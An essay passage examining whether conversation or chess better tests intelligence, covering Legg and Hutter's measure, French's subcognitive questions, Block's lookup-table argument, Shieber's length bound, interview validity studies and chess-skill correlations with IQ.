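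An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed over and over. The agent guesses the number of heads each time, sees how the coins land, and keeps them if it guessed correctly. Almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

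Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is one environment in *E*, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards total at most 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

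Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A longer formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want agents that favour simple patterns in this way to do better on average.

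A chess program does badly on this measure. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The simple program would be useless at chess, but it would learn easy regularities in many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

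The formula supports testing machines in many environments, but it gives conversation no special place among them. Like a game of chess, a conversation with a human being is a single environment. To describe it, a program has to specify how that person would respond to anything the machine might say. This surely takes far more bits than the rules of chess and an opponent who plays it. If, for illustration, chess needs 1,000 bits and a human conversation partner needs a million, perfect chess would count 2^999,000 times as much as perfect conversation.

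A defender of conversation could reply that an interrogator can set up other environments inside the conversation. She can type the start of a number sequence, or invent a card game, explain the rules and play a few rounds. Success at many such simple tasks would count for much more in the formula than success at small talk. But a computer could present the same tasks without conversation, so the benefit comes from the variety of tasks, and talking is just a convenient way to supply it.

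Legg and Hutter also warn against confusing complexity with difficulty. They imagine an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. A conversation with someone who is delighted by every reply would be similar. The other person's mind may be the most complicated thing the machine ever deals with, but the machine could succeed without understanding it.

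The weights are the most disputable part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is no obvious reason to give a conversation less weight than a coin game. The formula is also hard to use. No program can calculate *K* exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

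### Questions that take a human life to answer

The psychologist Robert French accepts that conversation can cover almost any subject, but objects that this range is too wide. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Unable to define flight, they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and albatrosses. It tests for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thinks the Turing test likewise tests for thinking like a human.

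His evidence consists of what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the mostly unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. In one, people judge how plausible "Flugly" is as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then for a glamorous film star. Most English speakers would accept it for the bear, because it sounds like "cuddly" and "snugly", and reject it for the star, though few could say why. In another, people rate dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who crawled into a pile of leaves as a child will make the connection, though no definition of dry leaves mentions hiding.

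The interrogator first asks a sample of people from the human witness's culture a long list of questions about invented words and odd comparisons, and records their answers. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's. French argued that a machine without human experience would always lose, because nobody could program in answers to an endless supply of such questions.

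Typed questions can even reveal whether a witness has a human body. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) has the interrogator ask the witnesses to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. People find that their ring fingers won't come apart. He also asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a slap, cold soup, cold water on the head or a foot waking up after being asleep, and everyone he asked chose the foot.

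French thinks any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but that the test is too hard to be useful, like certifying people as strong only if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock, which nobody can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the charge of chauvinism is irrelevant, since Turing never treated failure as evidence against intelligence. That doesn't answer French's practical complaint, because a test that every machine fails can't distinguish the intelligent ones from the rest.

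Experiments can partly settle whether every machine would fail. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) described a simple program that answered such questions by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages, and concluded that a computer without a body could answer them. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, found that the program failed on even simple examples because it ignored context and how the words were related. The program may well have been too crude, but Turney had found the weak point in French's argument. People write constantly about smells, sore feet and piles of leaves, so a machine that has never experienced these things can still learn a lot about them from text.

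Language models have since learned from vastly more text by much better methods, and some have passed as human, which French in 2000 considered virtually impossible. Their success refutes his prediction for the test as people usually run it, but leaves open whether a model would pass what he meant by a rigorous test, in which interrogators bring long lists of questions they have already tried on a sample of people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in which a language model passed in Finnish, mentions an earlier test among rock climbers. That model knew the slang and facts of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about its bodily side. French would have looked for this sort of gap, which a hundred random questions about climbing facts would have missed.

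Part of French's objection applies only to imitation scoring. "Flugly" has a usual rating but no correct one, so an examiner who grades competence could leave it out and ask for a checkmate or a sum instead. French expected this answer and rejected it, arguing that any sufficiently broad set of questions will include some that depend on unconscious associations, and that nobody can separate these from the rest. He is persuasive about jokes, poetry and advertising slogans, where good judgement depends on how people react. But the correct answer to Turing's addition is 105721 whatever life the witness has led. Competence scoring therefore removes much of the human bias, though it also leaves out some of the subjects that made conversation attractive as a test.

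### What text leaves out

A conversation can cover almost any subject, but it can't test every ability. A machine might be able to explain how to tie a shoelace but not to tie one. In Harnad's example, a pen pal encloses a blue object with a letter and asks for comments on its colour, which a computer with no senses could not give. Many current language models can comment on a photograph, but a test that includes photographs is no longer purely text, and the photographs test sight, not movement.

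Harnad concludes that the right test is T3, which requires a robot. He also suspects that talking sensibly about real things depends on being able to deal with them, and that a machine that only handled words would therefore eventually fail as a pen pal. French agrees that language and the body are closely connected, but he argues that if typed questions can already detect a missing hand, the judge doesn't need to see the machine. His finger experiment is less secure than he supposed, because a machine that has read about it can report the result without having fingers.

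Turing deliberately left physical skills out of his test, and how much this matters depends on what the test is for. Someone choosing a machine to nurse patients needs to see it move. The omission matters less in a test of broad intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems across many subjects, because a paralysed person can have that ability in full. Chess doesn't test physical skills either. In Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov, a member of IBM's team sat at the board and made the machine's moves.

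## The number of possible conversations and the lookup-table objection

The case for conversation also rests on the premise that nobody can list in advance everything a speaker might say next, whereas the rules of chess fix the legal moves in every position. This contrast holds for single moves but is weaker for whole games, because a list of all possible chess games would also be far too long to write out.

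### Counting games and conversations

Shannon reached his figure of 10^120 games in two steps. De Groot's data on master games gave about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by White and one by Black allow 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side before somebody resigns:

$$(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$$

The rounding makes the total nearly 70 times too large, and counting moves only up to resignation makes it too small, but neither error matters at this scale. A machine that worked through a million games a second would need about 10^106 years to finish.

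Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that pairs every possible position with the correct move. It would have only about 10^43 entries, because many games pass through the same position and the correct move depends almost entirely on the position itself. He dismissed this as unfeasible too.

Conversation has no legal moves to count, but the predictability of English offers a substitute. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a paper of 1951, had a person guess passages letter by letter. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From such results Shannon calculated that each further letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, or roughly one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so every extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. An exchange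 of 1,000 characters, or about 180 words, therefore has about this many typical versions:

$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

"Typical" text is the sort that ordinary writers of English are likely to produce. There are far more possible strings of 1,000 letters and spaces, about 10^1431, but nearly all are gibberish.

The estimate is rough. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits would give 10^181 versions, and his upper bound would give 10^391. He measured book prose, including a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and left out digits and punctuation. Typed chat may be more predictable than book prose because people exchange so many stock phrases, or less predictable because they change the subject. The count also ignores unlikely remarks, which a hostile interrogator might choose deliberately.

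The two totals are also not directly comparable. Shannon's 10^120 includes every legal game, however absurd. If only three of the 30 moves available at each turn were worth considering, there would be about 10^38 sensible games. The choice of 1,000 characters is arbitrary, and about 400 would be enough to match 10^120. Still, conversations outnumber chess games by any reasonable count, and the gap grows as conversations get longer.

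### Why a large number proves little

There are about 10^400 pairs of 200-digit numbers, more than the estimated number of possible conversations. Nobody could store all their products, yet the method taught in school can multiply any pair using 40,000 single-digit multiplications and many additions. A machine that correctly multiplied a hundred random pairs would clearly have a method for multiplying, but its success would be almost no evidence that it could do anything else.

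Go is another example. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. This is more than in chess, and the larger number did hinder older search methods. Go programs lagged behind chess programs for about twenty years, but AlphaZero then learned both games in the same way.

Whether one compact procedure covers all the possibilities is what matters. Chess has such a procedure, which combines the rules, a search and some way to judge positions. It helps that a chess player can forget how the position arose, whereas a speaker usually has to remember what was said earlier. Brian Christian, an American writer who has competed against chatbots as a human witness, told The Paris Review that the questions in a television quiz could come in any order without affecting the answers, but a scrambled conversation would probably make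 no sense. He added that between old friends a pronoun can keep the same meaning for years. A procedure for conversation would have to keep track of all this and also include a procedure for multiplication, in case the interrogator asked for a product.

Designers can't list every chess game either, but they found a short procedure that makes the list unnecessary. The premise should therefore be that nobody has written down such a procedure for conversation. The two tests do differ in this way, but only given what people have discovered so far. The difference doesn't prove that no short procedure for conversation exists, or that any procedure that worked would amount to broad intelligence.

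### Block's machine

Some philosophers have worried about a machine that converses well with hardly any procedure at all. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, quotes a brief version of the idea that Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956. The full version came in 1981 from the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was attacking the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, which is less than the broad intelligence that a strong test looks for. His argument runs as follows:

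1. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. In some of these strings, one party's contributions are all sensible. There is a finite number of those too, so a very large and clever team could in principle write them all down. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the string's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.
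4. This machine would respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the interrogator said.
5. The machine has no intelligence, because it only finds and copies what its programmers thought of.

Block writes that the lookup-table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that a machine can give sensible replies without being intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how it produces them.

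The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Block supports it by imagining that the machine makes a clever pun. One of the programmers must have thought of that pun, and the others might well say how clever their colleague is. He doesn't extend this reasoning to everything people program, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it.

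He also gives a chess example, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other, and he looks like a genius because of a trick he read about in a comic. Shannon's dictionary of positions would be the chess version of Block's machine, especially if a master had supplied the moves.

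Block answers several objections. If the team finished its list last year, the machine would know nothing of recent events, but neither would a castaway like Robinson Crusoe, who could still be intelligent. The machine can pass tests only up to some maximum length, but the same is true of people, since nobody could pass a 500-year test. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

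### How large the table would be

Block estimated the number of strings from the psychologist George Miller's calculation that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed, admittedly at random, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings. He didn't think the size of this number harmed his argument, because a definition fails if anyone can describe a counterexample without contradiction.

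That is a fair reply if the Turing test is supposed to define intelligence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing as treating success only as good evidence of intelligence. On that reading, a machine that nobody can build doesn't weaken the test, because it will never pass it.

But Block also thought someone might build a smaller version. It could use Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words, or combine a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks. Its answers wouldn't have to be perfect, because people also misread questions, get bored and ramble.

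The American computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates how large an actual lookup table would have to be. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time. A keyboard with 95 characters allows about 10^989 such inputs, but most are nonsense, so he counts only messages of at most 85 words, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for names and punctuation. This leaves about 3 × 10^367 possible inputs on each turn. The observable universe contains about 2 × 10^185 Planck volumes, a unit far smaller than an atom, so even with one entry in each, it would be far too small to hold the replies to the interrogator's first message. McDermott estimates that the whole table for an hour of about 50 exchanges would have around 10^17,500 entries.

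Each entry in the table needs timing as well as words, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and an interrogator would notice if she didn't. McDermott therefore stores a time with every character of every reply.

Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs an enormous set of continuations for Pradeep and nearly identical sets for Fred and Michio. A programmer would naturally keep a single set with a blank for the name. McDermott rules this out because a program with blanks is no longer a pure table, and anyone who adds enough such devices to make it fit in a computer is doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence. The result might or might not be intelligent, but Block's argument would no longer settle the question, because it depends on the machine only copying.

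### Who would write it

McDermott also argues that a table written by a team of people would be an illegitimate entrant, like a radio link to a person in the next room. If a hidden actor answered the interrogator's questions as Aunt Bertha, this would plainly be cheating, since the interrogator would be talking to a person. Instead of one actor, 10^367 tiny actors could each prepare a reply to one possible message before the interrogator sent it. Larger troupes could prepare replies two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the entire hour in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine.

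Apart from blind luck, McDermott can think of only one other way to make the table. Suppose that scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind and was as intelligent as she is. Software often speeds up a program by computing some of its results in advance. Applied without limit, this technique could compute the program's reply to every possible first message, then to every possible second message, and so on to the end of the hour. The result would be equivalent to Block's table. The program's behaviour would stay the same throughout, and McDermott can find no step at which its intelligence would disappear. He concludes that nobody is entitled to assume that the table is stupid.

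This argument is less convincing than his arithmetic. The lack of a clear dividing line does not show that nothing has changed. A full head of hair differs from a bald one, even though no single hair makes the difference. It is also hard to see why the model may do what the actors may not, since working out Aunt Bertha's reply to every message in advance looks very much like having her act out every conversation. McDermott answers that the conversion is mindless, but a tape recorder is mindless too, and no one credits it with the intelligence of the person on the tape. Block probably has the stronger argument about whether a table would think, but the table cannot exist, and that matters more for the strength of the test.

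### How long a test has to be

Shieber uses the size of the table to set a minimum length for the test. He grants that Block is right in principle, so he proposes a revised claim: a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The storage condition excludes a machine that memorises every reply. A transcript doesn't show how much storage a machine uses, so Shieber needs another way to check this.

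He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In an ordinary proof, one party writes out an argument and the other checks it. In an interactive proof, the checker asks unpredictable questions and accepts a small chance of error, which she can make as small as she likes by asking more. In the imitation game, the interrogator is the checker, and a good result in 1,000 random tests leaves almost no doubt that the machine could pass at least half of all possible tests.

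A machine that had memorised its replies would therefore need to have stored them for at least half of all the possible conversations. Shieber then asks how long the conversations must be before this becomes physically impossible. Estimates based on the physics of black holes and the age of the universe put the amount of information it can hold at about 10^120 bits. He raises this to 10^200 to be safe. At one bit per character, the number of typical conversations passes that limit at the following length:

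$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670 \text{ characters}$$

Shieber estimates that this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The limit is much lower for storage that people could conceivably build. A billion one-terabyte drives could cover conversations of only about 73 characters, even if each prepared reply took just one bit.

Shieber's estimate of one minute is slightly too short, because the table needs to cover only what the interrogator might type. The machine's replies follow from its earlier choices, so all 670 characters must come from the interrogator, who would need around three minutes to type them at 40 words a minute. Those characters must also be as hard to predict as ordinary prose.

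Block anticipated a change like Shieber's and objected that somebody would always find another counterexample. His example was a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It wouldn't need an exponentially large memory, and he thought it wouldn't be intelligent, though he admitted that this would take some discussion. Many people would disagree with him about that machine, though few would call the lookup table intelligent. But he is right that ruling out one way of passing without intelligence doesn't rule out all the others.

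### What this rules out for language models

Language models are far too small to be tables of this kind. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If it used all of them as a lookup table, with one bit for each reply, it could cover about 44 characters of typical English from the interrogator, or roughly eight words. A model a thousand times larger would cover only ten more characters. Models respond sensibly to messages hundreds of words long, so they must work out most of their replies in some way.

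The arithmetic rules out only the lookup table, and many kinds of program lie between that table and a broadly intelligent machine. ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, was certainly not a giant table, since the version Block describes needed only about 200 lines of code, yet he calls it "totally without intelligence". A language model can also memorise a great deal without storing whole conversations. It could keep phrases, facts and common patterns of argument and fit them together, much as McDermott's programmer fills in the blank for Pradeep's name.

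A machine that answers new questions on law, cookery and grief must have either several methods or one that works across many subjects. The evidence of this breadth comes from the variety of the questions. The number of possible conversations adds little to that evidence, though it is so large that the interrogator can be sure the machine hasn't looked up the answers.

### The Chinese room

Block objects to one particular way of producing the replies, but the American philosopher John Searle raised an objection in 1980 that would apply to every program, whatever its size. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer that follows a program needn't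 understand anything either.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. McDermott thinks Searle mistakenly picked out one part of a computer, treated it as a person and asked what that person would know.

The objection applies to chess as well. If the rules of Turing's 1948 "paper machine" had used code numbers instead of the pieces' names, its operator could have played without knowing that the game was chess. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should deny both that Deep Blue understood chess and that any program that passes the imitation game understands the conversation.

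### Memorised openings and small talk

No machine can store every conversation or every chess game, but people and machines both rely on stored lines at the beginning. Chess players call this stock of known moves "the book". Known moves can make up a whole game. According to Radiolab's *The Rules Can Set You Free* (2011), all 40 games at the 1863 world draughts championship in Glasgow were draws, and 21 of them were identical from the first move to the last.

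Chess players usually go beyond the known openings eventually. For the same programme, the analyst Frederic Friedel followed a game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura and checked each position against a database of recorded games. White's first move had occurred in 1,775,000 of them, and Black's reply cut the number to 514,518. The number was 2,428 after the first capture and had dropped to 19 a few moves later. It fell to zero when White castled, after about ten moves on each side. Friedel said that players used to know two to six moves by heart and now know 16 or 20.

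Christian compares this with small talk. *Out of Book* (2026), a teacher's account of Christian's chapter on chess, describes greetings and farewells as mostly scripted, like chess openings and endings, with the interesting part in the middle. A short chat with a stranger may never leave the script, and many of the best chatbots did well by keeping judges inside it. Some people try to extend the script. Christian's book *The Most Human Human* mentions a dating coach who was building a database of text messages and recording how well each one worked, down to the punctuation.

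When Christian was a human witness in a Turing test competition in 2009, he tried to get away from small talk as fast as he could, because the programs could handle it "by rote". He told The Paris Review that if a judge had asked about the weather, he would have said that it was grey and rainy but that he lived in Seattle, so he was used to it. The extra detail gives the judge something to ask about that a script is unlikely to cover.

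Shieber's calculation does not hold if the questions are predictable. If an interrogator asks five questions, each from the same list of a hundred, there are only ten billion possible sequences. At 100 characters a reply, a table covering all of them would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Most of the evidence of intelligence in a conversation therefore comes after the pleasantries, just as most of it in a chess game comes after the opening.

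New moves expose a player who knows only the book, but not one who has a method. The position that Carlsen and Nakamura reached was not in Friedel's database, but a chess program could still have found a good move there by its usual search. A remark can be new in the same limited way. A question about how to comfort a neighbour whose tortoise has died may never have been asked in those words, but people have written a great deal about grief and pets, and a language model can draw on that writing. To test whether the model's ability extends any further, an interrogator has to ask about something for which it has no close precedent, which is hard to identify when the model was trained on so much text.

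## What job interviews and chess ratings reveal about human intelligence

Teachers sometimes question pupils aloud to tell understanding from memorised answers, and Turing used this practice to defend the imitation game. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, nobody can know that another person thinks without being that person. He wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it continually.

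Turing illustrated the viva voce, or oral examination, with an invented exchange between an examiner and a witness who has supposedly written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody would want to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of a Dickens novel, would probably not mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Someone who had learnt the sonnet by rote could recite the line but would struggle with these questions, because each one builds on the previous answer.

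The case for conversation assumes that people already judge one another's intelligence by talking, and that they do so well enough to rely on. Turing gave no evidence of how often examiners judge correctly. Job interviews can provide some evidence, because employers later see how well the people they hired do the job. Psychologists have studied the results for decades, and *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined data on 86,311 people.

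### How well interviews predict job performance

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers by a scheme they fixed in advance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewers ask whatever they like. Psychologists measure how well each kind works by the correlation between interview scores and later performance, which is 0 if the two have no consistent connection and 1 if the scores predict performance perfectly.

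For many years the standard figures came from a summary by Schmidt and Hunter (1998), which has been cited more than 6,500 times. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that many of these figures were too high. The last column of the table converts the newer estimates into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will also be the better worker, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

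| Method | 1998 correlation | 2022 correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured interview** | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| **Test of job knowledge** | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| **Work sample** | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| **Test of general mental ability** | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| **Unstructured interview** | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of *r* gives this chance:

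$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Interview scores account for about 18% of the variance in job performance when interviews are structured and less than 4% when they are unstructured. These figures are the squares of the correlations between scores and performance.

The old figures were too high because researchers had adjusted them too much. Employers see only the performance of people they hired. If they hired the candidates who interviewed best, those people's interview scores lie close together, which makes the correlation between scores and performance lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier reviews took the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every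 study. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never chosen those people by the method under study, so their results needed little adjustment.

Results also vary widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for structured interviews falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, and that the correlation for unstructured interviews falls below zero about as often.

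These figures weaken the case for conversation, because an open-ended conversation is more like an unstructured interview than a structured one, and structure roughly doubles the correlation. But developers who know a structured interview's questions can prepare a machine for them. An examiner could avoid this by writing new questions for each test and still fixing the scoring scheme in advance.

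### How far interview ratings reflect mental ability

Job performance depends on effort, health and getting on with the boss as well as on intelligence, and even formal tests of mental ability predict it less well than structured interviews do. An interviewer might judge a candidate's intelligence correctly and still be wrong about how the candidate will perform in the job.

A more direct check compares interview ratings with scores on ability tests. *A meta-analytic investigation of cognitive ability in employment interview evaluations* (Huffcutt, Roth and McDaniel, 1996) did this across 49 studies and found an average correlation of 0.40. At that level, the candidate with the higher interview rating also has the higher test score about 63% of the time. The correlation includes a statistical correction, so it may be somewhat too high, as the older figures for job performance were. Interviewers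 have often read the candidate's CV, so their ratings may partly reflect education and past jobs.

However, most interviewers are not trying to measure intelligence. Donsbach, in *Personnel Selection*, summarises a later review of 47 interview studies, which found that interviewers most often rated personality and social skills, followed by mental ability and job knowledge. Someone who set out to judge only intelligence might therefore do better than 0.40. Like most interviewers, the interrogator in the imitation game has a different aim, which is to spot a machine.

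### Confidence in random answers

In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, their grades, clinical work, honours and dropout rate did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had originally chosen.

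Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, describe this case and ask why people keep trusting such interviews. They had 76 Carnegie Mellon University students each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one term. Before predicting, the interviewers also learned the student's average from earlier terms. Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no.

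For 26 of the interviewers, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random halfway through the interview. The interviewee answered yes if the first letters of the last two words in a question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you enjoy maths?" would get a yes and "Do you enjoy statistics?" a no, regardless of what the interviewee actually enjoyed.

None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers rated whether they had learned something valuable on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.31 among those who got random answers, 3.00 among those who got true answers to the same kind of question, and 3.12 among those who could ask anything. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the ratings do not suggest that interviewers noticed when the answers became worthless.

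The interviews did not improve the predictions either. Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades. Most of the students also predicted the grades of someone they had not interviewed, using only background information, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.61. They would have done slightly better, at 0.65, by repeating the person's earlier grade average. Dana and colleagues think the interview gave the students irrelevant impressions, which diluted the useful information they already had.

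This second finding is less certain than the one about confidence. When 64 other students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, they predicted about equally well with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* also cites a 2021 paper by Highhouse and colleagues, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*.

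The students who watched recordings were still poor at spotting random answers after Dana and colleagues told them that half the recordings were random. They recognised 29 of the 32 genuine interviews but also took 19 of the 32 random ones to be genuine. In a third study, 169 students read about the methods and ranked the kinds of interview they would want before predicting someone's grades, and 57% preferred a random interview to none.

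The yes-or-no format made the deception much easier than it would be in an open conversation. Either answer makes sense after almost any yes-or-no question, whereas a random reply to "Why?" would probably expose the deception. The results show that an interviewer's feeling of having got to know someone is poor evidence, but not that people will accept any nonsense as intelligent. A similar readiness to find meaning in replies helped the chatbot ELIZA. An examiner in Turing's sonnet example could guard against this by writing down, before the witness replies, what would count as a bad answer.

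### The effect of a voice

People also judge the same words differently depending on whether they hear or read them. In *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015), 18 business students at the University of Chicago recorded short pitches to the employer they most wanted to work for. Then 162 museum visitors each watched a pitch on video, listened to the audio alone or read a transcript. They rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the candidate seemed compared with an average candidate, from −5 to 5.

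| How visitors met the pitch | Average rating of intellect |
|---|---|
| **Video** | 1.09 |
| **Sound only** | 0.91 |
| **Transcript** | −0.70 |

Hearing the candidate's voice made a measurable difference, but seeing the candidate did not. This could be because transcribed speech reads badly, so Schroeder and Epley ran a second experiment that included pitches the students had written instead of spoken. Readers rated these no higher than the transcripts.

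Hearing a candidate speak also influenced professional recruiters. In the last experiment, 39 recruiters from large companies, whose jobs included hiring from this same group of students, heard or read one of three pitches. Those who listened rated the candidates' intellect at 5.63 out of 10, while those who read rated it at 3.65. The listeners were also more interested in hiring the candidates.

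Nobody measured the candidates' actual intelligence, so listeners could have judged it more accurately than readers. Earlier research that Schroeder and Epley cite found that listeners are better at guessing what a speaker is thinking and feeling. But when actors read out the students' written pitches in another of their experiments, ratings of the students' intellect rose from 1.37 to about 2.35. An actor's voice carries no information about the writer's intelligence, so at least that increase must be a mistake.

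Turing's choice of typed text removes this source of error. A spoken version of his game would bring it back, because judges might think a machine with a lively voice was more intelligent than its words alone would suggest.

### Chess skill and measured intelligence

Chess avoids the problem of unreliable judges because a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength, depends only on game results. If strong players were usually much more intelligent than weak ones, chess could be a better test of human intelligence than conversation, even though a machine can play it without any general ability.

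Chess skill is only weakly correlated with cognitive ability. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed) was 0.24. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected a mistake in how they had weighted the results. This lowered the average to 0.22, and the links with acquired knowledge and mental speed were no longer statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.22, the stronger of two players has the higher ability score about 57% of the time.

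The original analysis found a stronger link among children than among adults. For reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults. It was also 0.32 in players without a rating and 0.14 in those with one. This could mean intelligence helps people learn the game and matters less once they have years of experience. But all the adults had ratings and most of the children did not, so the data can't separate the effect of age from that of skill. The rated players were also more alike in strength than rated players in general, which lowers any correlation, as happens when an employer hires only people who interviewed well.

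Chess players' skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19). Its correlation with visual and spatial ability was only 0.13, although chess might seem to depend on picturing the board.

Studying only strong players can give a misleading picture of how intelligence relates to chess skill. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested 57 young players. Practice had the most influence on how well they played, but intelligence still explained some of the differences after allowing for practice. Among the best 23, however, the more intelligent children tended to be weaker players, with a correlation of −0.51, because they had practised less. Selection alone can create such a pattern. If children can reach the top group either by learning quickly or by practising for a long time, many of those who get there with little practice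 will be quick learners.

Playing chess seriously may be a better sign of a person's intelligence than playing it well. In the five studies that reported IQ, players averaged about 120, higher than roughly nine people in ten. Clever people may be more attracted to the game, and the people in these studies may not be typical players.

By these figures, conversation tracks intelligence somewhat better than chess does, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.22. The comparison is rough, because Huffcutt and colleagues corrected their figure for statistical distortions, while Burgoyne and colleagues left theirs mostly uncorrected. Both correlations are far too low for either conversation or chess to serve alone as a test of a person's intelligence.

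### From people to machines

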